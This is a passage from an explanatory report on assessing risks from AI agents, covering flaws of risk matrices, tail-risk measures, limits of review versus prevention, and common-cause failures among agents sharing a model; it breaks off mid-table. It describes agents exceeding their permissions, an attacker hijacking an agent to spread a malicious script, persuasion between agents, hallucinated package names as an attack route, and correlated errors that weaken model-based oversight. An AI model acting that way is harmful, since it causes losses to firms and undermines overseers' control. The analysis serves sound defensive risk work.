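Even a well-designed matrix helps only if people understand it. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested people's understanding in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants saw invented flood risks and answered 18 questions that required comparisons, such as which risk a local government had reduced the most.

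In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix got 7.6 questions right on average, and those who read a short paragraph got 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner scored slightly higher than those who read the paragraph.

Much of the difficulty came from the labels. The matrix numbered its bands from 1 to 5, although each likelihood band stood for a probability about five times as high as the one before. In the second experiment, participants who saw the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead scored 10.4 on average, compared with 7.6 for those who saw 1 to 5. The new labels also helped people who read text without a matrix, so the improvement came mainly from showing the true scale.

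These experiments tested understanding and did not measure whether anyone made better decisions at work. Most participants had no experience with risk matrices, and each matrix showed only one or two risks. A matrix might help more when a manager has to survey thirty risks.

Multiplying labels from 1 to 5 can also give equal risks different scores. Suppose each step on both axes stands for a fivefold increase. Then risks at (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3) are the same size, but multiplying their labels gives 5, 8 and 9. Krisper explains that such labels show only an order, like places in a race, so their products have no meaning. Multiplying them is still common. Wolters Kluwer criticises an example matrix from the UK Civil Aviation Authority that multiplies its ratings, because this implies that one combination is twice as risky as another.

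Colours can mislead people too. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the flood experiments, describes later studies in which people preferred to move a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The leaflet recommends avoiding colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

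The same bias could distort spending on agent safeguards. Suppose a safeguard reduces the operations agent's harmful actions from 0.125 to 0.09 a year. Under SP 800-30, the likelihood falls from "low" to "very low", and if the impact is "very high", the risk falls from moderate to low. Another safeguard reduces a different agent's harmful actions from 0.9 to 0.11 a year, but that agent's likelihood stays "low" and its risk stays moderate. A manager who wants to report fewer moderate risks would buy the first safeguard, although the second prevents over 20 times as many harmful actions. Cox concluded for similar reasons that companies cannot allocate resources effectively from a matrix's categories alone.

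The choice of bands is also partly arbitrary. JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel changed the boundaries between categories and found that small changes could greatly alter the order of the risks. A related problem arises when an estimate could fall on either side of a boundary. If the operations agent's hazard per action could be ten times higher or lower than the assumed 1 in 100,000, it would cause between 0.0125 and 1.25 harmful actions a year. With a "very high" impact, its risk could be low, moderate or high, but the overseer has to pick one cell. Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz, in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, studied an alternative that shows this uncertainty by drawing each risk as a two-dimensional interval.

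### The case for matrices

Defenders of matrices accept many of these points but think the critics expect too much. Talbot, a risk consultant who also offers risk-assessment software, argues that matrices are for setting rough priorities. A risk among a company's ten most serious needs attention, and its exact rank hardly matters. In his view, most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix in isolation. For example, a leaking kitchen pipe may be a low risk, but a company should still fix it because a plumber is cheap.

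Talbot adds that a matrix prompts discussion. An engineer who thinks a deletion is "unlikely" and a manager who thinks it "likely" must explain their reasons before choosing a cell, and one of them may know that last month's backup failed. That discussion may be worth more than the rating, and it costs little, which matters to a company that has hundreds of agents and cannot commission a detailed study of each.

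His reply that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of risks is weaker. Anyone who knows the four numbers for agents A and B can rank the agents by multiplying each one's two numbers, and the matrix gets the order wrong only because it replaces the numbers with bands. But when nobody has reliable numbers, as is common with new AI systems, multiplying guesses may not be much better than using the matrix. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI as still at an early stage compared with other safety-critical industries, and lists matrices among the common ways to combine qualitative ratings.

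Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found more than 100 papers that documented the use of risk matrices but no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions, according to JPT. They argue that those who recommend the method should have to prove that its inconsistencies do no harm.

Using a matrix only as a rough first sort deals with some flaws better than others. Coarse cells, inconsistent colours and confusing labels affect a matrix for a bridge or an oil well as much as one for an agent, and they are acceptable in a first sort if someone then examines the important risks more closely. Accumulating risks and factors that move together are worse problems for agents, which take thousands of actions and may control their own safeguards. Examining risks one at a time does not reveal either problem, because the danger lies in how the risks or factors combine.

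A first sort also depends on how people use the result. The preferred practice in workplace safety, according to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, is to treat the colours as indicators that assist a decision, not as strict rules. This is harder when a rating determines how much testing an agent receives. Closer analysis can correct a rating that is too high, but an agent mistakenly rated "low" may never receive it. The company could guard against this by analysing a random sample of low-rated agents each year as thoroughly as the high-rated ones.

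## Rare and extreme losses

An agent can get a low rating by mistake if nearly all of its accidents are small. Suppose that 99 in 100 of the operations agent's harmful actions cost the company $20,000 each. In the remaining case, the agent deletes the backups along with the database, and the company loses $50 million. The average cost of a harmful action is then:

0.99 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $50,000,000 = $519,800

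The rare catastrophe contributes $500,000 of this average, or 96%. No accident costs close to the average, since the usual one costs 1/26 of it and the catastrophe costs 96 times it.

With 0.125 harmful actions a year, the catastrophe happens about once every 800 years. A company that ran the agent for ten years would have almost a 99% chance of seeing only small accidents or none, so its records would suggest that an accident costs $20,000.

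### The usual, the average and the worst

The agent's rating depends on which of these losses the overseer enters as the consequence. Suppose the company calls a loss below $100,000 "low" impact, a loss of up to $1 million "moderate", a loss of up to $10 million "high" and anything larger "very high". NIST's SP 800-30 then gives these results:

| What the overseer rates | Loss | Impact | Likelihood | Risk |
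|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual harmful action | $20,000 | Low | Low | Low |
| The average harmful action | $519,800 | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The worst loss, with the likelihood of any harmful action | $50 million | Very high | Low | Moderate |
| The worst loss, with its own likelihood | $50 million | Very high | Very low | Low |

The only "moderate" rating, in the third row, results from overstating the catastrophe's frequency by a factor of 100. The last row is accurate, but it gives the catastrophe the same rating as the usual accident, even though the catastrophe adds $62,500 a year to the expected loss and the usual accidents add about $2,500.

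If the agent destroyed the database and backups once every 11 years, the company would lose about $4.5 million a year on average. The likelihood would still be "very low", and the table would give a low risk.

The FDA's draft sets no numerical thresholds, so an assessor would have to use judgement to choose among the operations agent's usual, average and worst loss.

### Quantiles and expected shortfall

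*Tail risk* is the part of the risk that lies in rare outcomes far worse than the typical one. Banks measure it in two main ways. A *quantile* is the loss that a given share of cases do not exceed. For example, 99% of the operations agent's harmful actions cost $20,000 or less, so $20,000 is the 99% quantile. *Expected shortfall* at the 99% level is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. If Q(u) is the quantile at level u, the expected shortfall at level τ is the average of all the quantiles above τ:

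ES(τ) = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from τ to 1

The table below gives both measures for the operations agent, assuming that its harmful actions happen independently.

| Measure | One harmful action | One year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $20,000 | $0 |
| Average | $519,800 | About $65,000 |
| 99% quantile | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 99.9% quantile | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected shortfall at 99% | $50 million | About $6.3 million |

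The 99% quantile does not reflect the catastrophe, and would still be $20,000 if the catastrophe cost $5 billion. The 99.9% quantile only just reflects it. If the catastrophe happened once every 1,100 years instead of every 800, the 99.9% quantile for a year would drop from $50 million to $60,000. The expected shortfall would fall much less, to about $4.6 million, because it depends on the size and frequency of the losses in the tail.

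In the simulation of attacked customer sessions described earlier, Nagaraj and Lee found a 99.9% quantile of $373,084, or 210 times the expected loss. Only 3% of sessions were attacked, but attacks caused 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The factor of 210 is illustrative because it follows from inputs that Nagaraj and Lee chose. The made-up numbers for the operations agent give a factor of about 770 for a year's losses.

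### The open-ended top category

Range compression is worst in a top severity band with no upper limit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk could be. The top category, "catastrophic", covered financial losses from $100 billion to "$10T+", so a $10 trillion loss got the same label as one a hundredth the size.

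Even specialists found the boundaries between loss categories hard to set. Saeri and colleagues planned to start the top category at $10 billion, but raised the threshold because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss belonged to no category.

Because the "very high" impact band has no upper limit, the operations agent's rating stays the same however far its worst loss rises above $10 million. Suppose the company gives the agent access to a second, much larger database, and the worst loss rises from $50 million to $500 million. The average loss per harmful action rises from $520,000 to about $5 million, but the impact is still rated "very high". Splitting a database into ten parts with separate passwords wouldn't lower the rating either, even if it cut the worst loss from $500 million to $50 million.

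### Weitzman's dismal theorem

How much rare losses add to an average depends on how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger. An organisation might lose $1 million once every 100 years, $10 million once every 1,000 years, $100 million once every 10,000 years, and so on. Each size of loss adds $10,000 a year to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as larger losses are included. If each tenfold larger loss were 100 times rarer instead, the losses would add $10,000, $1,000, $100 and so on, and the total would settle at about $11,100 a year.

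Both lists have a *fat tail*, which means that the probability falls more slowly than exponentially as losses grow. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people learn about a risk from limited data, and that they can dominate an economic analysis. He called the result the dismal theorem. In its simplest version, the argument runs as follows:

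1. Future growth in consumption follows a bell curve, which has a thin tail, but nobody knows how wide the curve is.
2. People estimate the width from a finite number of observations, so they must allow for the chance that the true curve is wider than it looks.
3. Averaging over the possible widths produces a curve with a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as the bell curve's.
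4. The poorer people become, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. This value rises faster with the size of a disaster than the disaster's probability falls.
5. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and the worst disasters dominate any comparison of costs and benefits.

Weitzman removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he linked to the value people place on civilisation's survival. The answer is finite but depends heavily on that minimum, which nobody knows how to set. He allowed one exception, for cases where the total damage is already known to be limited, such as a risk to a small part of a society's assets.

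The exception probably covers the operations agent, which can ruin one company but not the world economy. Step 2 still applies to it. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a copy for a year, the copies fail independently, and none has a catastrophe. At the assumed rate, the chance of seeing no catastrophes would be 29%. With 95% confidence, the companies could rule out only rates above about 3 catastrophes per 1,000 company-years. The expected loss from catastrophes could still be as high as $150,000 a year per company, more than twice the assumed figure.

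### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the dismal theorem needs very strong assumptions. The tail must be fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk. The second list above shows that a fat tail alone is not enough. Nordhaus studied tails in which the probability falls as a power of the loss, where a higher exponent means a thinner tail. For these tails, the theorem holds only if the standard measure of risk aversion is at least the exponent plus one.

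He estimated the exponent from falls in economic output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for all large declines and about 2.4 for the most extreme ones. Even the lower figure would require a risk aversion of about 3.4, whereas Weitzman used 2 as a plausible value. These data cannot settle the matter, because Weitzman was worried about disasters worse than any on record.

Nordhaus also objected that a society following Weitzman's model would spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. And a large expected loss need not change the best decision. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their size would not affect what a government should do.

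He proposed a more practical test, in which an official who writes building codes first plans for earthquakes that happen at least once a century, then repeats the analysis for rarer and rarer ones. The official can rely on the analysis if the safe distance from the fault levels off, but if it keeps growing, there is no best policy.

The operations agent passes this test, provided the overseer considers sufficiently rare events. If the overseer ignores everything rarer than once in ten years, even the $20,000 accidents barely count and the agent seems to need few safeguards. Once the overseer includes events that happen once every 1,000 years, protecting the backups becomes the priority. Including events that happen once every 10,000 years makes no further difference in this example.

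The two economists later came closer to agreeing. In the published version of his reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus found "no universal rule" for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman came to value the theorem mainly as a "warning flag" that analysts should take extreme damages seriously. Dethier, who writes about method in climate economics, argues that they disagreed less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in a decision. An overseer makes the same kind of choice when leaving an accident off the list because it seems too unlikely.

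### When detection and repair are not enough

A company could set a limit directly on extreme losses, such as a 99% expected shortfall of no more than $1 million a year. The operations agent's expected shortfall is about $6.3 million. Could better monitoring and faster repairs bring it below the limit?

Theorem 1.6 in Nagaraj and Lee gives conditions under which they could not. It covers three kinds of safeguard. Review detects and blocks harmful actions, repair reverses the damage or limits its spread, and prevention makes an action impossible, for instance by withholding a permission. The theorem assumes that only prevention affects irreversible catastrophes. Let θ be the least that such a catastrophe costs and p its probability, taken from the worst attack scenario under consideration. Without prevention:

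expected shortfall at level τ ≥ θ × min(1, p / (1 − τ))

At best, review and repair eliminate all losses except those from catastrophes. If the probability p of a catastrophe is below 1%, catastrophes make up a share p/0.01 of the worst 1% of cases, and each causes a loss of at least θ.

For the operations agent, p is 0.125% a year and θ is $50 million, so the expected shortfall cannot fall below $6.25 million. Perfectly reviewing and repairing every smaller accident would reduce the $6.3 million shortfall by only about $30,000. To meet its limit, the company would have to make at least 84% of the catastrophic cases impossible.

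This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee accept that the assumption needs a separate defence for each system. If review blocks a catastrophic action with probability q, they note, the bound shrinks to (1 − q) times its original size. Anthropic's results on human and automated approval suggest some values for q:

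| Review before each action | Share of catastrophic actions blocked | Lower bound on expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $6.25 million |
| A person, at the testers' average rate | 13.6% | $5.4 million |
| The classifier, at its rate on real overreach | 83% | $1.06 million |
| The classifier, at its rate on planted commands | 89% | $0.69 million |

With the classifier, the company might meet its limit without prevention, but that depends on the classifier performing as well on catastrophic actions as it did on the planted commands. The rate for real cases comes from just 52 examples. Without prevention, a human approver who performed like the testers would not come close to meeting the limit.

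The assumption is most realistic when checks happen after the action, because an engineer who reads the logs the next morning cannot stop a deletion. It is also fairly realistic when the harm comes from a series of steps, none of which looks dangerous on its own.

Even good review may leave too many catastrophes if an agent works at a large scale. Nagaraj and Lee simulated review that blocked 90% of the harmful actions it examined. Irreversible losses still occurred in at least 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions, or about 660 a year for a firm that runs a million sessions annually. With enough review and repair, the 99% quantile of losses fell below their limit of $2,500 a session, but the expected shortfall never did, so a firm that tracked only the quantile would have thought its safeguards were sufficient.

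Whether a loss can be repaired or has to be prevented also depends on the agent's permissions. The $50 million loss is irreversible only because the operations agent can reach every backup. If the company keeps one copy where the agent has no access, the same deletion is still expensive, but engineers can repair it. The company still has to prevent leaks, because no backup can undo them.

### Rating every catastrophe "high"

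Defenders of matrices could deal with much of this by adding a rule that a risk is "high" if its worst outcome is catastrophic, however unlikely that outcome is. The operations agent would then get a high rating, and its overseer would look more closely at the backups. The rule is easy to apply and doesn't require a probability that nobody knows.

However, the rule uses only one factor, severity, and people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any agent. An agent that schedules meetings might attach a secret takeover plan to an invitation and send it to a competitor. The rule would give this agent the same rating as the operations agent, so the overseer couldn't tell which to examine first. Like the society in Nordhaus's asteroid example, the company would have to treat a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe as seriously as a one-in-a-hundred chance.

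Such a rule might do little to distinguish between risks. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the experts' average estimates gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years, so the rule would rate all 24 "high". The risks differed only in their probabilities, for example 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information, if nobody took extra precautions.

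An overseer could count only "credible" catastrophes, but deciding which are credible means judging likelihood again. Under a more specific rule, an engineer would check whether the agent's permissions allow it to delete the database and every backup. This check doesn't require estimating a probability, but it depends on which actions the agent can take, and neither axis of the matrix covers that.

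### How little is known about the probabilities

If the rating includes likelihood, someone must estimate it for failures that have never happened. Recent surveys show that these estimates can vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) includes answers from 1,321 AI researchers about the chance of an existential catastrophe. The middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The language models in the study agreed much more closely, at around 10%, although more expensive models tended to give higher estimates. Their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

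The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers over three rounds, yet they still differed most about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that these experts are not proven forecasters, and that there are no past frequencies to start from for risks such as misalignment, where an AI system pursues unintended goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes loss of control over AI as a risk with uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity.

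Narrower questions are difficult too. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help ransomware attackers. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it. Another gave identical estimates for easy and hard tests of AI skill, although an AI system that passes harder tests should help an attacker more. Workshop participants quoted in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that few people know enough about both AI and the field where the harm would occur.

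There may also be catastrophes that nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this the central limitation of current risk analysis, because analysts cannot assign a probability to a scenario they haven't listed. Kaplan and Garrick at least acknowledge the gap by including a line for "other" scenarios, but a record without catastrophes provides little information about events this rare.

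These surveys mostly concern harm to whole societies, so a company cannot use them to estimate how often an agent will destroy its backups. Tests of agents do not provide that figure either. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 safety evaluations and found none that reported everything needed to estimate an agent's chance of exceeding its limits on each attempt. For example, 79 counted an agent that ran out of attempts as having failed, and only 26 treated stopping safely as a separate outcome. Researchers therefore cannot yet estimate the hazard of ordinary overreach from published tests, and they are much further from estimating the hazard of a catastrophe.

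The estimate of one catastrophe per 100 harmful actions by the operations agent could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. At one in 1,000, the average harmful action would cost about $70,000, and at one in 10, about $5 million. The catastrophe would add between $6,250 and $625,000 a year to the company's expected loss. A separate backup that costs $5,000 a year and reliably prevents the catastrophe is worth buying anywhere in that range. Having engineers make all deletions themselves, at perhaps $100,000 a year, would pay for itself on average only towards the top of the range.

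## Many agents built on the same model

Thousands of firms may run agents on the same underlying model, and a fault in that model could make many of the agents do harm at once. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. A rating of a single deployment, however accurate, does not reveal this danger. A company that keeps a separate backup has dealt with its own worst accident, but it still cannot tell whether other companies will have an accident on the same day.

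### One rating for two different risks

Suppose again that 1,000 firms each run the operations agent. A firm "fails" if its agent takes at least one harmful action in a year, and each firm has about a 12% chance of failing.

If the failures are independent, about 118 firms fail in a typical year, give or take 10. More than 150 would fail only about once in a thousand years.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the model's developer releases a faulty update that makes every agent do harm. In years without a faulty update, each firm has a 1.94% chance of failing. A single firm's overall chance of failing in a year is still about 12% (10% + 0.9 × 1.94%), but now all 1,000 firms fail together in one year out of ten, on average.

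| | Independent failures | Possible faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's chance of failing in a year | 12% | 12% |
| Average number of failing firms a year | 118 | 118 |
| Failing firms in a typical year | 118 | 19 |
| Average number of failing firms in the worst tenth of years | 136 | 1,000 |
| Chance that firm B fails in a year when firm A fails | 12% | 85% |

An assessor at one firm using NIST's SP 800-30 would rate the likelihood "low" in both cases, and the impact would also be the same.

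Past records can make the shared risk look smaller than it is. There is a 59% chance that five years pass without a faulty update. During those years, about 19 of the 1,000 firms fail annually, so each firm appears to fail about once in 50 years. The likelihood rating would drop to "very low" for every firm, although the danger of a shared failure had not changed.

A shared failure can also make the damage at each firm worse. Outside specialists who can restore 200 databases a month can handle 118 failures spread over a year, but if 1,000 firms call them in the same week, some will wait five months. A firm's recoverability therefore depends on how many others need help at the same time, which its assessor cannot see.

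### The CrowdStrike outage

A common-cause failure of this kind happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows computers running its protection software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. This was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but it included some at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world.

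Customers could delay new versions of the software, but not this type of file, which CrowdStrike sent out quickly so that the software could recognise new threats. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so staff had to restart them by hand and delete the file.

A faulty model update could be harder to spot. A crash is obvious within minutes, while an agent that has become slightly worse at checking backups may seem normal for weeks. But the same file crashed nearly every computer that loaded it, whereas agents on the same model do not always act alike.

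### A loss floor that does not shrink

Nagaraj and Lee call a group of agents that share a model a *fleet*. In the simplest version of their analysis, each agent's harm has two parts. A shared shock occurs with probability p and does harm M to every agent. Each agent also does harm of its own, which averages μ and is independent of the other agents' harm.

In a large fleet, the independent harms average out, but the shock does not. The expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches a fixed level:

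expected shortfall at level τ → M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

The formula holds if p is no larger than 1 − τ. Nagaraj and Lee's example uses illustrative inputs of M = 1, p = 3%, μ = 0.15 and τ = 95%. The worst 5% of cases include the 3% with a shock, so a shock occurs in 60% of these worst cases. The expected shortfall is therefore 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, while the expected harm is only 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave an expected shortfall of 0.752.

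The same thing happens with the operations agents. If failures are independent, the share of firms that fail in the worst tenth of years averages about 18% with 100 firms, 14% with 1,000 and 12% with 10,000. With the faulty update, the share is 100% for any number of firms. An insurer therefore could not reduce the shared risk by covering more firms that use the same model.

For irreversible harm, prevention lowers this floor, as it does for a single agent. Nagaraj and Lee find that exposing fewer agents to the shock also lowers it. A staged release can do this. If the developer sent each update to 100 firms first and noticed the fault in time, about 120 firms would fail in a bad year instead of 1,000. A staged release doesn't help if the fault appears only under rare conditions, such as at the end of the financial year, and those conditions arise after every firm has the update.

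### Contagion between agents

Agents can also fail together because one agent's failure causes another's. Suppose an attacker takes over one operations agent and makes it save a malicious script in a library that other agents copy from. Each of those agents may then spread the script further.

Nagaraj and Lee describe the spread with a *branching ratio*, β, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises. If β is below 1, the outbreak dies out. At 0.9, it reaches ten agents on average, including the first. If β is above 1, an outbreak can reach a share S of the whole fleet, where:

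S = 1 − e^(−βS)

At a ratio of 1.1, S is about 18%, and at 2 it is about 80%. So a small change in how closely agents are connected can turn an outbreak of ten agents into one that reaches a large part of the fleet, and no single firm's rating would show that change.

Splitting the fleet into isolated groups limits the damage. With a ratio of 2 and eight equal groups, an outbreak that starts in one group reaches at most 10% of the fleet. But an attacker who can start an outbreak in every group reaches 80% again.

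A compromised agent may not need a technical weakness to spread harm, because it can send another agent a request that looks authorised. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, technical connections alone give a ratio of 0.8, which is below the threshold for an outbreak. Persuasion adds 0.4, which raises the total to 1.2, and an outbreak can then reach 31% of the fleet. Adding the two ratios assumes that an agent persuaded by a message can spread the harm both through technical connections and by persuading others. If it can only pass on the message, the fleet in this example stays below the threshold.

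For the 1,000 firms, contagion probably matters less than the faulty update, because most of their agents never communicate. Contagion matters more inside a company with many connected agents, or where several firms' agents use the same tools.

### Agents that defer to one another

Suppose a regional power failure leads some operations agents to move their systems to a second data centre. If other agents see this and do the same, that data centre may become overloaded. This can happen even if no agent is faulty or has been attacked, and even if the agents all run on different models.

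In Nagaraj and Lee's analysis, each agent adds a share λ of its peers' average harm to its own. This multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ), so a share of one half doubles it. In a large fleet, a constant λ does not create a shared risk, but a λ that rises in a crisis, as agents defer more to their peers, does. In one example, λ is 0.1 in ordinary conditions and 0.6 in a crisis that occurs 3% of the time. Average harm rises from 0.167 to 0.375 in the crisis, even though the agents have no model, prompt or tool in common.

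Nobody has tested whether agents defer more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call this assumption a conjecture. They describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) that repeated a study of herding among financial professionals, with language models as the traders. The models followed their private information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models copied others more when copying was profitable and they were instructed to maximise profit. How much agents defer may therefore depend on the instructions a company writes, which outsiders usually don't see.

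### How often models share mistakes

The 10% chance of a faulty update is invented. The studies here measure how often different models make the same mistakes on tests, not how often faulty updates occur. If competing models share many mistakes, we would expect copies of one model to share even more.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. Among 71 models on one set of about 14,000 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

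Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of up to 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some overlap in rejections is legitimate, because weaker applicants should rank low at every firm. But no firm could tell from its own results how many of the applicants it rejected were also rejected everywhere else.

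*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Its measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that two models would reach by chance, given how accurate they are. The comparison used only multiple-choice questions.

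Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail at once, which is the risk that matters for a whole population of agents. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted 2.3%. However, 17 problems is a small number, and errors in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

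Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected from independent judges. Kohli converts the average correlation r between k judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. In the faulty-update example, where two firms' failures have a correlation of 0.83, the formula gives 1.2 independent firms, so spreading risk across all 1,000 firms is little better than relying on one.

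There is also evidence against a general convergence among models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, across 62 tasks, but 0.90 among a group of weaker models. How strongly models' errors correlate thus depends heavily on the task and on which models a researcher compares.

A wrong answer on a test is also very different from a deleted database. For 1,000 agents to fail on the same day, they must share a weakness, and something must trigger it in all of them at about the same time. One possible trigger is a malicious software package. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that five leading models all invented the same 104 names for packages that do not exist. If an attacker publishes harmful code under one of those names, agents on any of the five models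 might install it. An operations agent that installs software by itself would be exposed to this attack.

### Does variety among agents help?

Firms give their agents different instructions, tools and permissions, which should make the agents less likely to fail together. Agents' behavior also varies by chance. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that two runs of the same agent on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, even when all the tools worked.

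This objection is partly right. Suppose the faulty update gives each agent a 50% chance of failing instead of 100%, and the chance of failure in other years rises so that each firm's overall chance stays at 12%. About 500 firms then fail in a bad year, and about 75 in an ordinary one. The number of failures in a bad year is half what it was, but still more than four times the number expected if the failures were independent.

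Changing the instructions or the surrounding software may do little to make agents built on the same model fail in different ways. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), an agent's mix of failure types changed by less than 2–3 percentage points when the same model ran in three different software frameworks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then combined the programs by majority vote. The benefit of voting depended much more on the choice of model than on the programming language or the prompt. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but groups written by a single model achieved less than 30%.

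Different permissions limit harm more reliably than different prompts. If 600 of the 1,000 firms don't let their agents delete customer records, an update that causes wrong deletions can harm at most 400 firms, whatever the agents' prompts.

Firms could also use different models. Suppose they split equally among five models, each with an independent 10% chance of a faulty update in a given year. A faulty update would then make 200 firms fail instead of 1,000. The chance that at least one model has a faulty update in a given year rises to 41%, so disasters become more frequent but smaller. All five models would fail in the same year only once in 100,000 years on average.

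Real models do not fail fully independently, but mixing them can still help. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of a missile-defence program and ran each on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Every agent had received the same specification, and many of the shared failures came from its difficult or ambiguous parts. Even so, a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

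Using a second model to check the first is a related idea, and its benefit depends on accuracy as well as variety. If two models make errors with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is:

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured an error correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong in 4.2% of cases at the higher correlation and 3.3% at the lower one. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces this to 2.0%. Using different families barely changed how often both models accepted the same false claim, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, it rose slightly,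 from 8.4% to 8.9%. A company that wants a second model to approve deletions should therefore test how often both models miss a dangerous one, and not rely on the models having different makers.

### One repair for everyone

Sharing a model also has an advantage, because when the developer learns of a fault from one firm, it can fix the model for all 1,000. If such a fix halved the hazard per action, the firms would suffer about 62 harmful actions a year instead of 125. With 1,000 separately built agents, each firm might have to find and fix the same fault itself.

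Correcting the shared model works well when failures occur one after another, because the first few lead to a fix that protects the other agents. It helps much less when all the agents fail within hours. CrowdStrike quickly withdrew its file, but that did not restart the computers that had already crashed. Similarly, correcting the operations agent's model would not bring back deleted records.

Fast fixes also conflict with staged releases. If attackers are exploiting a weakness, every firm needs the fix immediately, but sending an untested fix to everyone at once could cause a shared failure. A developer could release ordinary updates in stages and send emergency updates to everyone at once, limiting the emergency updates to small, reversible changes.

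### Who could rate the whole population?

Financial authorities have begun to consider this problem. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in June that risks from autonomous agents "can materialise at great speed" and that people may find it difficult or impossible to override or remedy an agent's actions. The board proposed non-binding practices for financial companies, such as monitoring their use of AI and adapting staff controls to cover agents as "synthetic employees". A firm can follow both practices without learning how many other firms depend on the same model.

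*Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper by the Dubai Financial Services Authority and a Cambridge research initiative, addresses this gap more directly, though it is not official policy. In its foreword, Bryan Zhang, the initiative's co-creator, warns that firms with many different suppliers may still rely on the same models and infrastructure. A step that protects one institution can also worsen disruption elsewhere, for example if every bank disconnects from a shared service at once. Zhang concludes that no single firm or country can fully assess either problem.

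Several organisations could each see part of the picture:

| Organisation | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
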